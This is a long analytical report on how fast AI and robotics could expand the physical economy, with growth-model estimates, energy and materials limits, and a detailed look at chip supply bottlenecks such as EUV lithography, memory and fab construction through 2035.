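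Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and factory workers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots. Their figures are therefore estimates of how quickly a robot industry could start, and an industrial explosion would grow from that industry. Even in their plausible range, the world's robots would do only as much work as tens of millions of workers by 2030.

### Factories that copy themselves

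Twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories can make about twice as much, which economists call constant returns to scale. A country today can reinvest its output in more machines but not in more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If factories could also build robots to do the workers' jobs, that limit would disappear. 80,000 Hours cites a standard growth model by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 each make the economy grow by 30% a year, doubling it every 2.6 years.

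Davidson and Hadshar estimate a faster rate for the machines themselves, in two ways. They first compare what factories produce with what factories are worth. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints these as billions.) If all of that value went into new capital, the capital would double in

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2 years.

This leaves out the cost of labour, roughly half of the total, but they think running factories day and night would more than make up for it. They expect better management by AI to shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, to a year or less.

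The other method estimates the industry's doubling time from how long a robot takes to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts at twice the average pace would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in 5 months. But the robot's price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over a decade or so. An industry that doubled every year would have to pay for new factories almost at once. Allowing for that raises the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human planners and engineers lowers it to about one.

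Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this second method. Their main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but their appendix concludes with an estimate of a few years. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

Binder's estimate uses far more data. It draws on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief began compiling such tables in the 1930s, and the US government still publishes them. The latest detailed set covers 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Binder used both to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work and industry reinvested everything it made.

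With a single industry, the calculation is

**growth rate = (output − inputs used up − replacement of worn-out capital) ÷ capital.**

Take an invented industry that makes $1 of goods a year. It uses up 50 cents of them as inputs and 10 cents to replace worn-out machines, and it needs 80 cents of capital. It can grow at 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 50% a year, compounding continuously, and doubles in 17 months. The real calculation has to find a mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate, because machine makers can't outgrow steelmakers for long. If x lists every industry's output, then

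**x = Ax + Dx + rKx,**

where Ax is the goods that industries use up, Dx the replacements for worn-out capital, Kx the capital they need and r the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest possible r.

The table gives doubling times from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, converted from Binder's growth rates. In the rows marked "emergency", factories run about as hard as they could in a national emergency.

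| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour, factories run as now | 14 months |
| Industry pays for robots and chips, factories run as now | 15 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | just over 2 years |
| Industry pays for robots and chips, emergency | 11 months |
| The same, with construction delays and costlier mining | 14 months |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 26 months |

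Binder's summary that output would double "roughly every year" fits most of these rows. He also writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. But such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to over two years.

The cost of chips may matter more than he allows. Using Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, he assumes that one eight-chip server running at its full 8-bit speed replaces about 130 workers. At the 5% to 30% utilisation that Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated for OpenAI, it would replace between 7 and 40. That makes computing 3 to 20 times as expensive per worker replaced, and his tenfold test covers most of that range.

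Other assumptions make his estimate too slow. It uses 2017 production methods, which companies chose because workers were expensive. In 1947 American factories used more labour and less capital for the same output, so with free labour the 1947 economy could have grown more than twice as fast as today's. Binder also considers removing offices and other facilities needed only by human staff, and building cheaper machines that wear out sooner. With these changes he puts the doubling time at four to eight months, though he is less sure of some of the individual gains.

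These figures don't describe the first few years, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools. It would first have to build the industries that build everything else. In Binder's central case, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Machinery and metal production grow much sooner because they start from a small base. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, which is comparable with Denain and Rivière's plausible range if production keeps rising quickly after their third year.

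Chip factories may be the slowest part to expand. Binder doubts they would hold back the whole economy, but says he has not investigated them in detail.

### Energy and materials

The energy needed to make solar panels may limit how fast self-copying factories could multiply. Today's panels take about a year to generate as much energy as went into making them. If all their output went into making more panels, the number of panels would double in about eight months. If only a third did, because the economy also needed energy for steel, robots and other uses, doubling would take about two years. However capable its robots were, an economy powered only by panels like today's could not double every few weeks.

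Other sources of power would loosen this limit at first. Binder calculates that coal and gas could support growth for much longer than oil, whose cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown about fourfold. Burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate, so he also models an economy that runs on solar power with batteries, or on nuclear power. At today's costs, such an economy would double in closer to two years than one. The payback time could also fall a lot. No physical law fixes it at a year, and duckweed, a small water plant, captures enough sunlight to double in days.

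Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow overall growth. Among metals, copper is the hardest case. If the economy grew tenfold, mines would have to use poorer ores, and extracting each tonne of copper would take about 3.3 times as much equipment. At still lower grades, the copper sits inside ordinary rock and would take perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to separate. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be somewhat larger.

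### How growth could speed up

If robots became twice as cheap to make, the same factories could make twice as many, and the robot population would grow twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves, which show how costs fall as an industry produces more, to estimate how soon this would happen. Across the whole economy, output has to double about three times before costs halve. It takes 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy, and only 0.2 for computer chips. They have no reliable data for robots, so they assume that robot production has to double between one and five times for costs to halve.

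Suppose the robot population takes a year to double at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. The table shows how long the doubling time would take to fall to about three weeks, a sixteenth of a year.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time until doubling takes three weeks | Growth in the robot population by then |
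|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 years | 16× |
| 3 | 5.6 years | 4,000× |
| 5 | 9.4 years | 1 million× |

The explosion takes either two or nine years to reach full speed, depending on the assumption about learning, and the evidence for that assumption comes from other industries.

Davidson and Hadshar think energy would eventually limit the number of robots. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each needed 100 watts, like a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them, a billion times the number of humanoids made so far. By the time there were that many, the doubling time would fall to a few days if each halving of cost took five doublings, and to a few hours if it took three. If it took only one, the doubling time would fall to less than a second, which shows that these curves can't be extended that far.

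They acknowledge that they counted only robots and left out the other machines, factories and infrastructure an economy needs. Robot production has so much room to improve because people have made so few robots. The electricity industry is already large, and 5% of the Earth's sunlight is about 3,000 times what the world's power stations generate now. If power equipment set the pace, growth from today's output to that level would cut the doubling time to about 25 days, assuming it halves with every three doublings of output, or 74 days, assuming it halves with every five.

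Construction time would slow things further. Binder's third post includes a simple formula for this. If capital could grow at a rate *a* with no delays, and new factories take a time *L* to start producing, the actual growth rate *r* satisfies

**r = a × e^(−rL).**

If costs fell 16-fold, an economy without delays would double in three weeks. If new factories still took six months to start producing, it would double in three months. Companies would therefore have to speed up construction as well as cut costs. Robot crews working around the clock might make construction faster.

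The last of Davidson and Hadshar's stages is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build a wide range of structures. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area for their weight through which to absorb materials. Bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build up an industry from scratch. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats can double in about six weeks. On that basis, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the number of machines could eventually double in days or weeks.

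Flies and rats show that complex things with brains can copy themselves quickly, but they don't show that a machine that copied itself that quickly could make steel, turbines or chips. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that such machines would first multiply and then, instructed by AI, switch to building larger ones. Nobody has designed such a machine. Machines might be able to copy themselves faster than these animals, because evolution selected the animals for survival as well as speed. Nanotechnology would make this stage very fast if it arrived, but an industrial explosion could happen without it, and none of Binder's yearly doublings depend on it.

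### What economists doubt

Many economists expect AI to raise growth only modestly, because the tasks that AI can't do will hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. In their model, making anything takes many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so even unlimited output of most tasks gives limited output overall. For example, adding a hundred robot cooks to a restaurant with one human waiter wouldn't let it serve many more meals.

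They fitted the model to the history of American automation and simulated the future. Growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be with constant growth, and 19% higher in 2060. Their version is preliminary, and the numbers depend on ChatGPT's estimates of how much of each industry had been automated at different times.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that American business would have had almost no productivity growth since 1950 if no more tasks had been automated. When they let automation reach every task, growth in their model eventually becomes explosive, with income rising without limit in a finite time. Binder's conclusion is therefore compatible with their theory, but he assumes that AI can do all the work from the start, whereas they assume that automation spreads at a pace consistent with the past.

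Binder argues that output could still grow substantially if a few tasks resisted automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it. That task would then have 20 times as many workers, so output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more people. The calculation conservatively assumes that no other task can substitute for the remaining one, but it also assumes that the freed workers can do that task. If it were specialised surgery or approving the safety of new reactors, retraining them could take years.

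*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) lists ways the model may miss what is new about AI. The model treats innovation as improving every task in the same way, but companies would have strong reasons to direct research at whichever task was holding them back. It also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow through investment. Jones and Tonetti calibrate it on more than 40 years of data, which leaves out most of what AI has learned to do in the past few years. Coey adds that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

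Economists who have modelled AI as a full substitute for workers get faster growth. 80,000 Hours reports that with the default settings of Epoch AI's GATE model, output doubles within five years, and after 15 years it is 30 times its starting level and growing by 50% a year. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, describe a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which growth no longer depends on human labour but follows the supply of computing power.

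In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu's opponent warns that economists built their growth models for ordinary conditions, and that simplifications that are harmless there might not be at growth rates nobody has seen. Besiroglu replies that growth has already accelerated more than once, after the invention of farming and again in the Industrial Revolution. Those accelerations make another less surprising, but they took generations, so they are weak evidence on whether an economy could double in a year.

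Demand might also run out. One reader of Binder's first post asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. After that, growth would have to come from new wants or from investment that serves no consumer directly, such as an arms race.

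Governments could slow the process more directly. *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, a summary of an essay by the economist Eli Dourado, argues that regulation and land-use rules hold back housing, energy and transport, and that better AI won't remove those rules. Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment but doubts it would stop it everywhere, because a state or country that allowed automated factories would soon be much richer and better armed than its neighbours. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in such a race. Competition would weaken many rules, but factories would still need power and land, and fewer places have enough of both to host an industrial explosion than would be willing to host one.

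People may also have to keep supervising AI because they can't trust it. Discover's *AI Will Drive Explosive Growth in the Global Economy* describes this as a possible bottleneck, since a factory that needs humans to check its decisions can't expand faster than its supervisors can work. Mistakes in a chemical plant or power station would also be more dangerous than mistakes in code.

Binder thinks a few years of slow adoption matter little, because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But in a forecast that ends in 2035, a delay that long could determine whether the explosion has begun by then.

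## What it takes to build chips faster

Even if chip factories didn't limit the growth of an AI-run economy as a whole, they could still limit the number of AI instances. AI that could do engineers' work might roughly triple yearly chip output within a year or two using existing factories and machines. Further growth would require new factories, which take two to three years to build, and more lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the advanced kind, and it plans to increase production by about 30% a year.

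### From design to data centre

Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips about every two years. Each generation takes longer than that to design, so teams work on several at once.

TSMC makes the chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that it later cuts into individual chips, or dies. To print a layer of circuitry, a lithography machine shines light through a stencil, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then add or remove material before the next layer. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a wafer from TSMC's 3-nanometre (nm) process goes through thousands of steps, including about 70 layers of lithography. A common rule of thumb is that each layer takes a day or more, so a wafer spends about three months in the fab.

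AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is ordinary memory (DRAM) stacked in layers and placed beside the processor. One stack of the newest kind moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, 20 to 40 times as much as the 64 to 128 gigabytes that ordinary memory moves along the same length of chip edge. But HBM uses three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory. By Patel's estimate, a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of memory.

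Packaging then joins the processor and the memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. The finished chips go into servers in a data centre. Patel says builders can finish a data centre in under a year, and that Amazon has done it in eight months.

The table shows how long each stage takes and how fast its capacity has grown. AI 2027 collected the growth figures in April 2025.

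| Stage | Time needed | Growth in capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Design | about 2 years between generations | 1.35× a year in speed per unit of chip area |
| Leading-edge wafers | 3 months per wafer, 2–3 years for a new fab | about 1.15× a year |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 2 years for a new fab | 2.5× in 2024, then about 1.6× a year expected |
| Packaging | less than a fab | 2.5× in 2024, then 1.6× a year planned |
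| Data centre | 8–12 months, plus weeks or months to install chips | – |

The stage that limits output keeps changing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that across 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of the dies made on 3 to 5 nm processes. Most of the other dies went into phones, PCs and ordinary servers, so more packaging and memory would have meant more AI chips.

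By 2026 wafers were also in short supply, because AI chips were moving to the 3 nm process. AI accounts for just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will account for 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, which summarises an analysis by SemiAnalysis. The analysts expected the 3 nm lines to run at over 100% capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC was sending some layers to other fabs, and thought TSMC would need at least two years to catch up with demand. The shortage arrived within a year of April 2025, when AI 2027 judged that wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production for three years.

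Memory will stay in short supply for longer. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. Patel says memory prices took about a year to reflect demand from reasoning models, and the makers took another three to six months to start building. Few new memory fabs will be ready before late 2027 or 2028. SK Hynix and Micron, two of the three main makers, have said the shortage will last until 2028 or even 2030.

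Patel says that when Google asked TSMC for more chips in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% more for 2026 and suggested planning for 2027. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said the shortage is of chips, not electricity, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

### Why lithography is a special case

About 20 of the 70 layers on a 3 nm wafer need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose 13.5 nm wavelength allows much finer patterns than older machines can print. The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine. It shipped 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Each costs $300 million to $400 million.

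Inside the machine, a laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin three times, and the tin gives off EUV light. About 18 mirrors, each made of many extremely thin layers, focus the light. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, accelerating at up to nine times the force of gravity, and the machine has to line up each layer of the chip with the one below to within about 3 nm. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes, then rebuilds and tests it there, which takes many months.

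The light source comes from San Diego, the optics come from Carl Zeiss in Germany, and the stage that holds the mask comes from Connecticut. Patel estimates that there are over ten thousand suppliers, including the suppliers' own suppliers. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss make the optics, and says nobody could train more of them quickly.

Higher prices for EUV machines would do little to discourage buyers. A gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, and the three and a half EUV machines needed to make its chips in a year cost about $1.2 billion. If ASML charged ten times as much, the data centre would cost only about a fifth more, even if the machines were used for nothing else. ASML and its suppliers could earn far more by expanding, but they have lived through several booms and busts and don't want idle factories.

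ASML fell short of an earlier production target, so it may also miss its current ones. In 2022 it planned to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*. Weak orders may explain part of the shortfall in 2025, but customers wanted far more machines in 2026, and ASML could still make only about 65 of the standard type.

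ASML now plans to expand faster. In July, it announced that it would raise EUV capacity by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028 (ASML, 2026). That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. In March, Patel had expected ASML to make 80 in 2027 and only a little over 100 a year by 2030, so the company's plan would reach that level about two years sooner. In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that both increases together would not meet demand and that the company was looking for more capacity from 2028 (ASML, 2026). Some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

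Each new model of EUV machine is also faster than the last. ASML (2025) expected chipmakers to add 30% more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024 with about the same number of new machines. The next model, due in small numbers in 2027, can expose 260 wafers an hour, up from 230. ASML expects a brighter light source to raise that to about 330 by 2030, according to KitGuru's *ASML machines could yield 50% more chips by 2030*.

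### How many H100e the machines can support

Patel's calculation starts from the number of exposures, or passes, that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs. The 3 nm wafers take

55,000 wafers × 20 EUV layers = 1.1 million passes,

and the 5 nm and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million. He assumes that a machine manages 75 passes an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it makes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes.

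Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives about 3.4 machines for each gigawatt of chips made per year, which he rounds to 3.5.

At AI 2027's 0.7 kW per H100e, a gigawatt can power about 1.4 million H100e. One EUV machine can therefore support about 0.4 million H100e a year. Calculating from money instead of power gives a similar result, as $50 billion buys about 1.8 million H100e at $28,000 each. At the 1.1 kW per H100e of OpenAI's data centres in 2025, a gigawatt would power only 0.9 million.

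Patel estimated in March that fabs had 250 to 300 EUV machines, and the next table starts from 275. It assumes that ASML keeps to its plan for 2027 and 2028, then makes 110 machines a year.

| End of year | EUV machines | H100e a year, all machines on AI | H100e a year, half on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 340 | 136 million | 68 million |
| 2028 | 535 | 214 million | 107 million |
| 2030 | 755 | 302 million | 151 million |

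Patel reached almost the same result for 2030, with 700 machines and 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by then, which would take about a quarter of that output.

The 35 million H100e that will probably be sold in 2026 would take only about 88 EUV machines, roughly a third of those in place at the start of the year. AI's share of advanced dies gives a similar figure. It was 12% in 2025, and would rise to about 30% if AI chip sales grew 2.5-fold and the number of dies per H100e didn't change. EUV machines are therefore not yet the limit, but Patel expects them to be in 2028 or 2029, once chipmakers have built enough fabs.

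The figure of 75 passes an hour is the most questionable part of the calculation, because ASML rates its current machines at 230. That rating is for a smaller dose of light than many layers need, and older machines are slower. But if fabs could reach the rated speed, a gigawatt would need little more than one machine, and every figure in the table would triple.

The table also assumes that chips get no better than Rubin. At the same pace, ASML would have shipped about 1,300 machines by the end of 2035, enough to make 520 million H100e a year with Rubin's technology. If spending on AI data centres rises to $2 trillion a year, buyers will want about 740 million H100e in 2035. To meet that demand, chips would have to deliver about 40% more computing power per EUV pass even if every machine worked on AI, or nearly three times as much if half did. Tripling over nine years requires growth of 13%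 a year. The industry has been improving speed per unit of chip area by 35% a year. Newer processes also need more passes, which offsets some of that gain, but the $2 trillion path still looks feasible.

Memory could also need fewer EUV passes. Manufacturers hope to build DRAM in many stacked layers around 2030 or soon after, which would let each pass make far more memory. If memory needed no EUV passes at all, a gigawatt of AI chips would take about 1.1 to 1.2 million passes instead of 2 million, and the same machines could support about 70% more AI chips.

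### How long a fab takes

Patel's estimate of two to three years for a fab covers the industry as a whole. TSMC has built most of its leading-edge fabs in Taiwan, so the estimate is probably a fair guide to building times there. American projects have often taken longer than planned. EnkiAI's *TSMC Semiconductor Capacity, 15% Price Hike on 3 nm Chips* lists the main delays:

| Fab | Original start | Revised start | Reason given |
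|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first | 2024 | 2025 | Shortage of skilled workers |
| TSMC, Arizona, second | 2026 | 2027–2028 | Negotiations over incentives, market conditions |
| Intel, Ohio | 2025 | 2027–2028 | Market conditions, late subsidies |

Only the first of these delays was caused by how quickly people could build. The companies delayed the other two fabs while they waited for subsidies or better prospects, and large enough demand for chips would remove those reasons to wait. So American delays from 2024 overstate how long a fab would take after AGI. They still show that skilled workers are scarce, but AI could ease the shortage by training and directing less experienced workers, as Davidson and Hadshar expect in other factories. With capable robots, the shortage would matter much less.

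AI could draft permit applications in hours, but officials would still have to approve them. A government that wanted chips badly enough could speed up approval by changing the rules. None of the three delays in the table was due to permits.

A fab is much harder to build than a data centre because its air must be kept so clean. Patel says a fab replaces all its air every three seconds, because a few particles can ruin a chip. But much of the extra time goes into planning, coordination and installing thousands of pipes and machines in the right order, which AI could probably speed up. If a fab could be ready in the eight months that Amazon needed for a data centre, installing and testing the machines would become the longest part of the project.

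Equipment supply is harder to speed up. A chipmaker that ordered an EUV machine in late 2026 might wait until 2028 or later, and then spend months reassembling it on site. EUV machines account for only about 28% of the cost of a 3 nm wafer, and a fab needs hundreds of other machines from suppliers that are also expanding.

A wafer's three months in the fab limit how fast engineers can learn. To improve a process, they change a step, wait for finished wafers and measure the results, so one line of experiments gets about four rounds a year. AI could design better experiments, run many side by side and get more from each set of measurements. Better scheduling could also shorten the part of those three months that wafers spend queuing between machines, but the chemical steps would take just as long.

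### How far money alone has moved capacity

The boom of 2025 and 2026 shows what capital can do without AGI. Packaging responded first, because its equipment is simpler, and grew 2.5-fold in 2024. EUV machine output is growing by around 30% a year. Memory makers could hardly increase output until their new fabs were ready, although some bought or squeezed out extra space. Micron, for example, bought a fab from a Taiwanese company that makes older kinds of chips. The price of memory for phones has tripled, and memory accounts for about 30% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026.

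Chipmakers have since sped up their plans. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML expects its equipment sales to memory makers to rise by about 75% in 2026, and its customers are bringing forward new fabs because they expect a chip shortage until at least 2028. Those orders will mostly add capacity from 2027 onwards.

Suppliers remain more cautious than their customers. *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has encouraged TSMC to double its leading-edge capacity over the next decade, which would be growth of only 7% a year. Elon Musk complained that Samsung, TSMC and Micron are comfortable expanding only up to a rate much lower than he would like. The Terafab project is his response, and Intel has since joined it.

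Musk wants Terafab to make a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab. If all of them were 3 nm logic wafers, they would take

12 million wafers × 20 layers ÷ 590,000 ≈ 400 EUV machines,

which is more than chipmakers now have. The project's target of a terawatt of AI chips a year would take about 3,500 machines once memory is included. ASML would need more than 30 years to make that many at 110 a year. Patel thinks Musk could put up the building in a year or two. He doubts that Musk could develop the manufacturing process quickly, because it depends on knowledge that TSMC has built up over decades and that even Intel and Samsung have struggled to match.

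Money alone has doubled the simpler parts of the supply chain in about a year, but increasing wafer production takes two to three years from the decision to build. After that, supply grows by tens of percent a year at most.

### What AGI could add, and how soon

AI that could do engineers' work could raise output by designing better chips for existing production lines, making better use of the fabs, taking wafers from phones and PCs, and adding new fabs and toolmakers. The first three give a one-off gain, because each has a ceiling.

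Designing chips is cognitive work, so AI could start on it straight away, but it is less clear how much raw speed it could add. AI 2027 expected a 2.4-fold improvement from Nvidia's B200 to Rubin, and attributed a factor of 1.2 to a larger area of silicon, 1.7 to the move to a 3 nm process and only 1.1 to everything else. Even in its scenario, where AI does most of the research by 2027, the average chip that year has 2.4 times the H100's speed per unit of area instead of 2.2, a gain of 9%. However, AI 2027 assumed that the AI researchers would mostly work on other problems.

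Bigger gains come from moving data faster. In Patel's comparison, Nvidia's Blackwell chips served large models such as DeepSeek's about 20 times as efficiently as its Hopper chips when each user got 100 tokens a second. Blackwell's arithmetic is only two or three times as fast, and TSMC makes both generations on closely related processes. Most of the difference came from faster links between chips. In the identity, faster links raise utilisation but not the number of H100e. Designers can also use lower precision, which makes arithmetic faster but may add nothing to the H100e count if models already use it. For H100e alone, a gain of 1.2 to 2 times seems reasonable. It would take one to two years, because a new design needs masks, three months in the fab, testing and usually at least one correction.

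Better use of existing fabs could raise output sooner. If 75 of every 100 dies on a wafer work today, perfect production would raise output by a third. Real yields are trade secrets, and designers already sell partly faulty AI chips with the faulty parts switched off, so the possible gain may be smaller. Fabs can also upgrade their machines. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that customers like upgrades because they add capacity quickly without new buildings. But the lines are already running at full capacity, and a faster EUV machine helps only if the machines around it can keep up. Output could plausibly rise to 1.2 to 1.5 times its current level over a few months to two years.

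AI companies can get wafers now used for phones and PCs mainly by paying more for them. SemiAnalysis expects smartphone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and 500 million to 600 million in 2027, as memory gets too expensive for cheaper models. The silicon used for the 12 GB of memory in one iPhone would make only 3 to 4 GB of HBM. Patel thinks there is little capacity left to take from phones and PCs, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix.

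The numbers partly support him. If AI took every 3 nm wafer in 2026, its supply of them would rise by a factor of 1.7, but in 2027 the factor would be less than 1.2, because AI will already have 86% of them. Companies could also make AI chips on older 7 nm lines, as Huawei does, but those chips would be slower and use more power. Splitting a large model across many small chips wastes time on communication, so the loss is greater than the difference in FLOP/s. Patel thinks companies could turn to the older lines if computing power became valuable enough. Altogether, a gain of 1.2 to 2 times within a year seems likely. The gain would be smaller the later AGI arrives, because AI will already be using more of the wafers.

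The next table collects these rough judgements. The gains apply to yearly output and not to the stock of chips.

| Source of growth | Gain in yearly output | Time until it pays off |
|---|---|---|
| Better designs on existing lines | 1.2–2× | 1–2 years |
| Higher yields and faster machines | 1.2–1.5× | a few months to 2 years |
| Wafers from phones and PCs | 1.2–2× | up to 1 year |
| All three together | 1.7–6×, middle about 3× | about 2 years |
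| New fabs | no fixed ceiling | 2–3 years, perhaps 1–2 with AI |
| New toolmakers | no fixed ceiling | 5 years or more, less with AI |

A threefold gain equals about two years of growth at 1.7 times a year, the rate that AI 2027's figures imply after 2027. The upper end of the range is unlikely because AI's memory supply would have to grow too. *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* by upcurious puts AI's share of the world's DRAM wafers at 20% in 2026. Tripling AI chip output with the same amount of memory per H100e would raise that to 60%. This is possible because consumer devices use more than half of all memory, but it would leave little for phones and laptops.

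Beyond that gain, output can grow only as fast as companies add fabs and machines. ASML plans to increase the number of EUV machines by about 25% a year until 2028, a rate that doubles the number in roughly three years. AI could help ASML and its suppliers train workers, find faults and redesign parts that are hard to make, but thousands of small companies, each with its own specialised equipment, would still have to adopt those changes.

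New toolmakers would take longer. ASML had EUV light working in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to make machines that fabs could use in volume. Work on its next type, High-NA, which prints finer patterns, began more than ten years ago. Samsung plans to use it in mass production from 2028 and TSMC from around 2030. China is trying to build its own EUV machines, and Patel expects it to have working ones by 2030 but not to make many. Some companies hope to generate the light with particle accelerators instead of ASML's tin droplets, but accelerators are also large and complicated. Patel thinks it very unlikely that anything simple will make EUV unnecessary.

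People did all this work, and they spent much of the time solving problems one after another. AGI could run many more attempts at once, but it would still have to build each prototype, print test wafers and find out what went wrong. If AGI arrived in 2030 and cut the time to develop and scale up a new machine from seven years to two or three, new toolmakers could be producing machines by 2033. The machines would then need fabs to house them, and the first chips from those fabs would reach data centres in about 2034.

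## What an industrial explosion would do to the number of instances by 2035

New fabs would deliver their first chips two or three years after AGI, so the effect of an industrial explosion by 2035 depends largely on how many years are left when those fabs open. If AGI arrives at the start of 2031 and chip output later doubles every year, the world would have about two or three times as many chips at the start of 2036 as it would otherwise. Better software could raise the number of instances much more, and sooner, because it runs on chips that data centres already have.

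### A small model

The following model is an illustration, not a published forecast. It sets the chip stock on the day AGI arrives at 1 and assumes that factories are adding 0.5 a year, because 80,000 Hours estimates that chips made in the past year provide about half of all AI computing power. Without an industrial explosion, output stays at 0.5 a year. With one, output stays at 0.5 a year for two years while companies build fabs, then doubles every year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* supports the two-year lag, estimating that a major upgrade to an existing fab takes about that long.

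If AGI arrives in January 2031, factories have five years to add chips before the start of 2036. At constant output the stock reaches 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5. With an explosion it reaches

1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 9.0,

or 2.6 times as much. The table adds a case with earlier AGI and a case in which output doubles every six months.

| Case | Stock without explosion | Stock with explosion | Ratio | Ratio if chips last five years |
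|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in January 2031, yearly doubling | 3.5 | 9.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| AGI in January 2028, yearly doubling | 5.0 | 65 | 13 | 25 |
| AGI in January 2031, half-yearly doubling | 3.5 | 33.5 | 9.6 | 13 |

The first three columns of numbers don't subtract retired chips. Retirement raises the ratio because old chips make up more of the stock when output is flat. If AGI arrives in 2028 and chips last five years, half of the no-explosion stock has been retired by 2036, compared with only 3 of the 65 units in the explosion case.

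Other simplifications matter less. Output in the model jumps at the start of each year. If it rose smoothly, the first case would end at 7 and the ratio would be 2.0. The 0.5 is also somewhat high for 2031, because by then the stock would be larger relative to a year's output. Using one third instead lowers the ratio from 2.6 to 2.4.

### Dates, lags and speeds

Each year of delay means roughly one fewer doubling of output. With AGI in January 2031, a lag of one year would raise the ratio from 2.6 to 4.7, and a lag of three years would cut it to 1.6. Moving AGI by a year has nearly the same effect, giving a ratio of 4.3 for January 2030 and 1.7 for January 2032. If AGI arrived in January 2034, the new fabs would open just as the forecast ended, so how fast output doubled afterward wouldn't matter.

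The explosion's eventual speed matters less because growth would reach it late. Doubling every six months from the day the new fabs open would have a large effect, but most published estimates put the first doubling of an automated economy at one to two years, with faster growth only after industry has gained experience. In the middle case of Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar, the doubling time halves after every three doublings. If AGI arrived in January 2031, the three yearly doublings would take up 2033, 2034 and 2035, so growth would speed up only in 2036.

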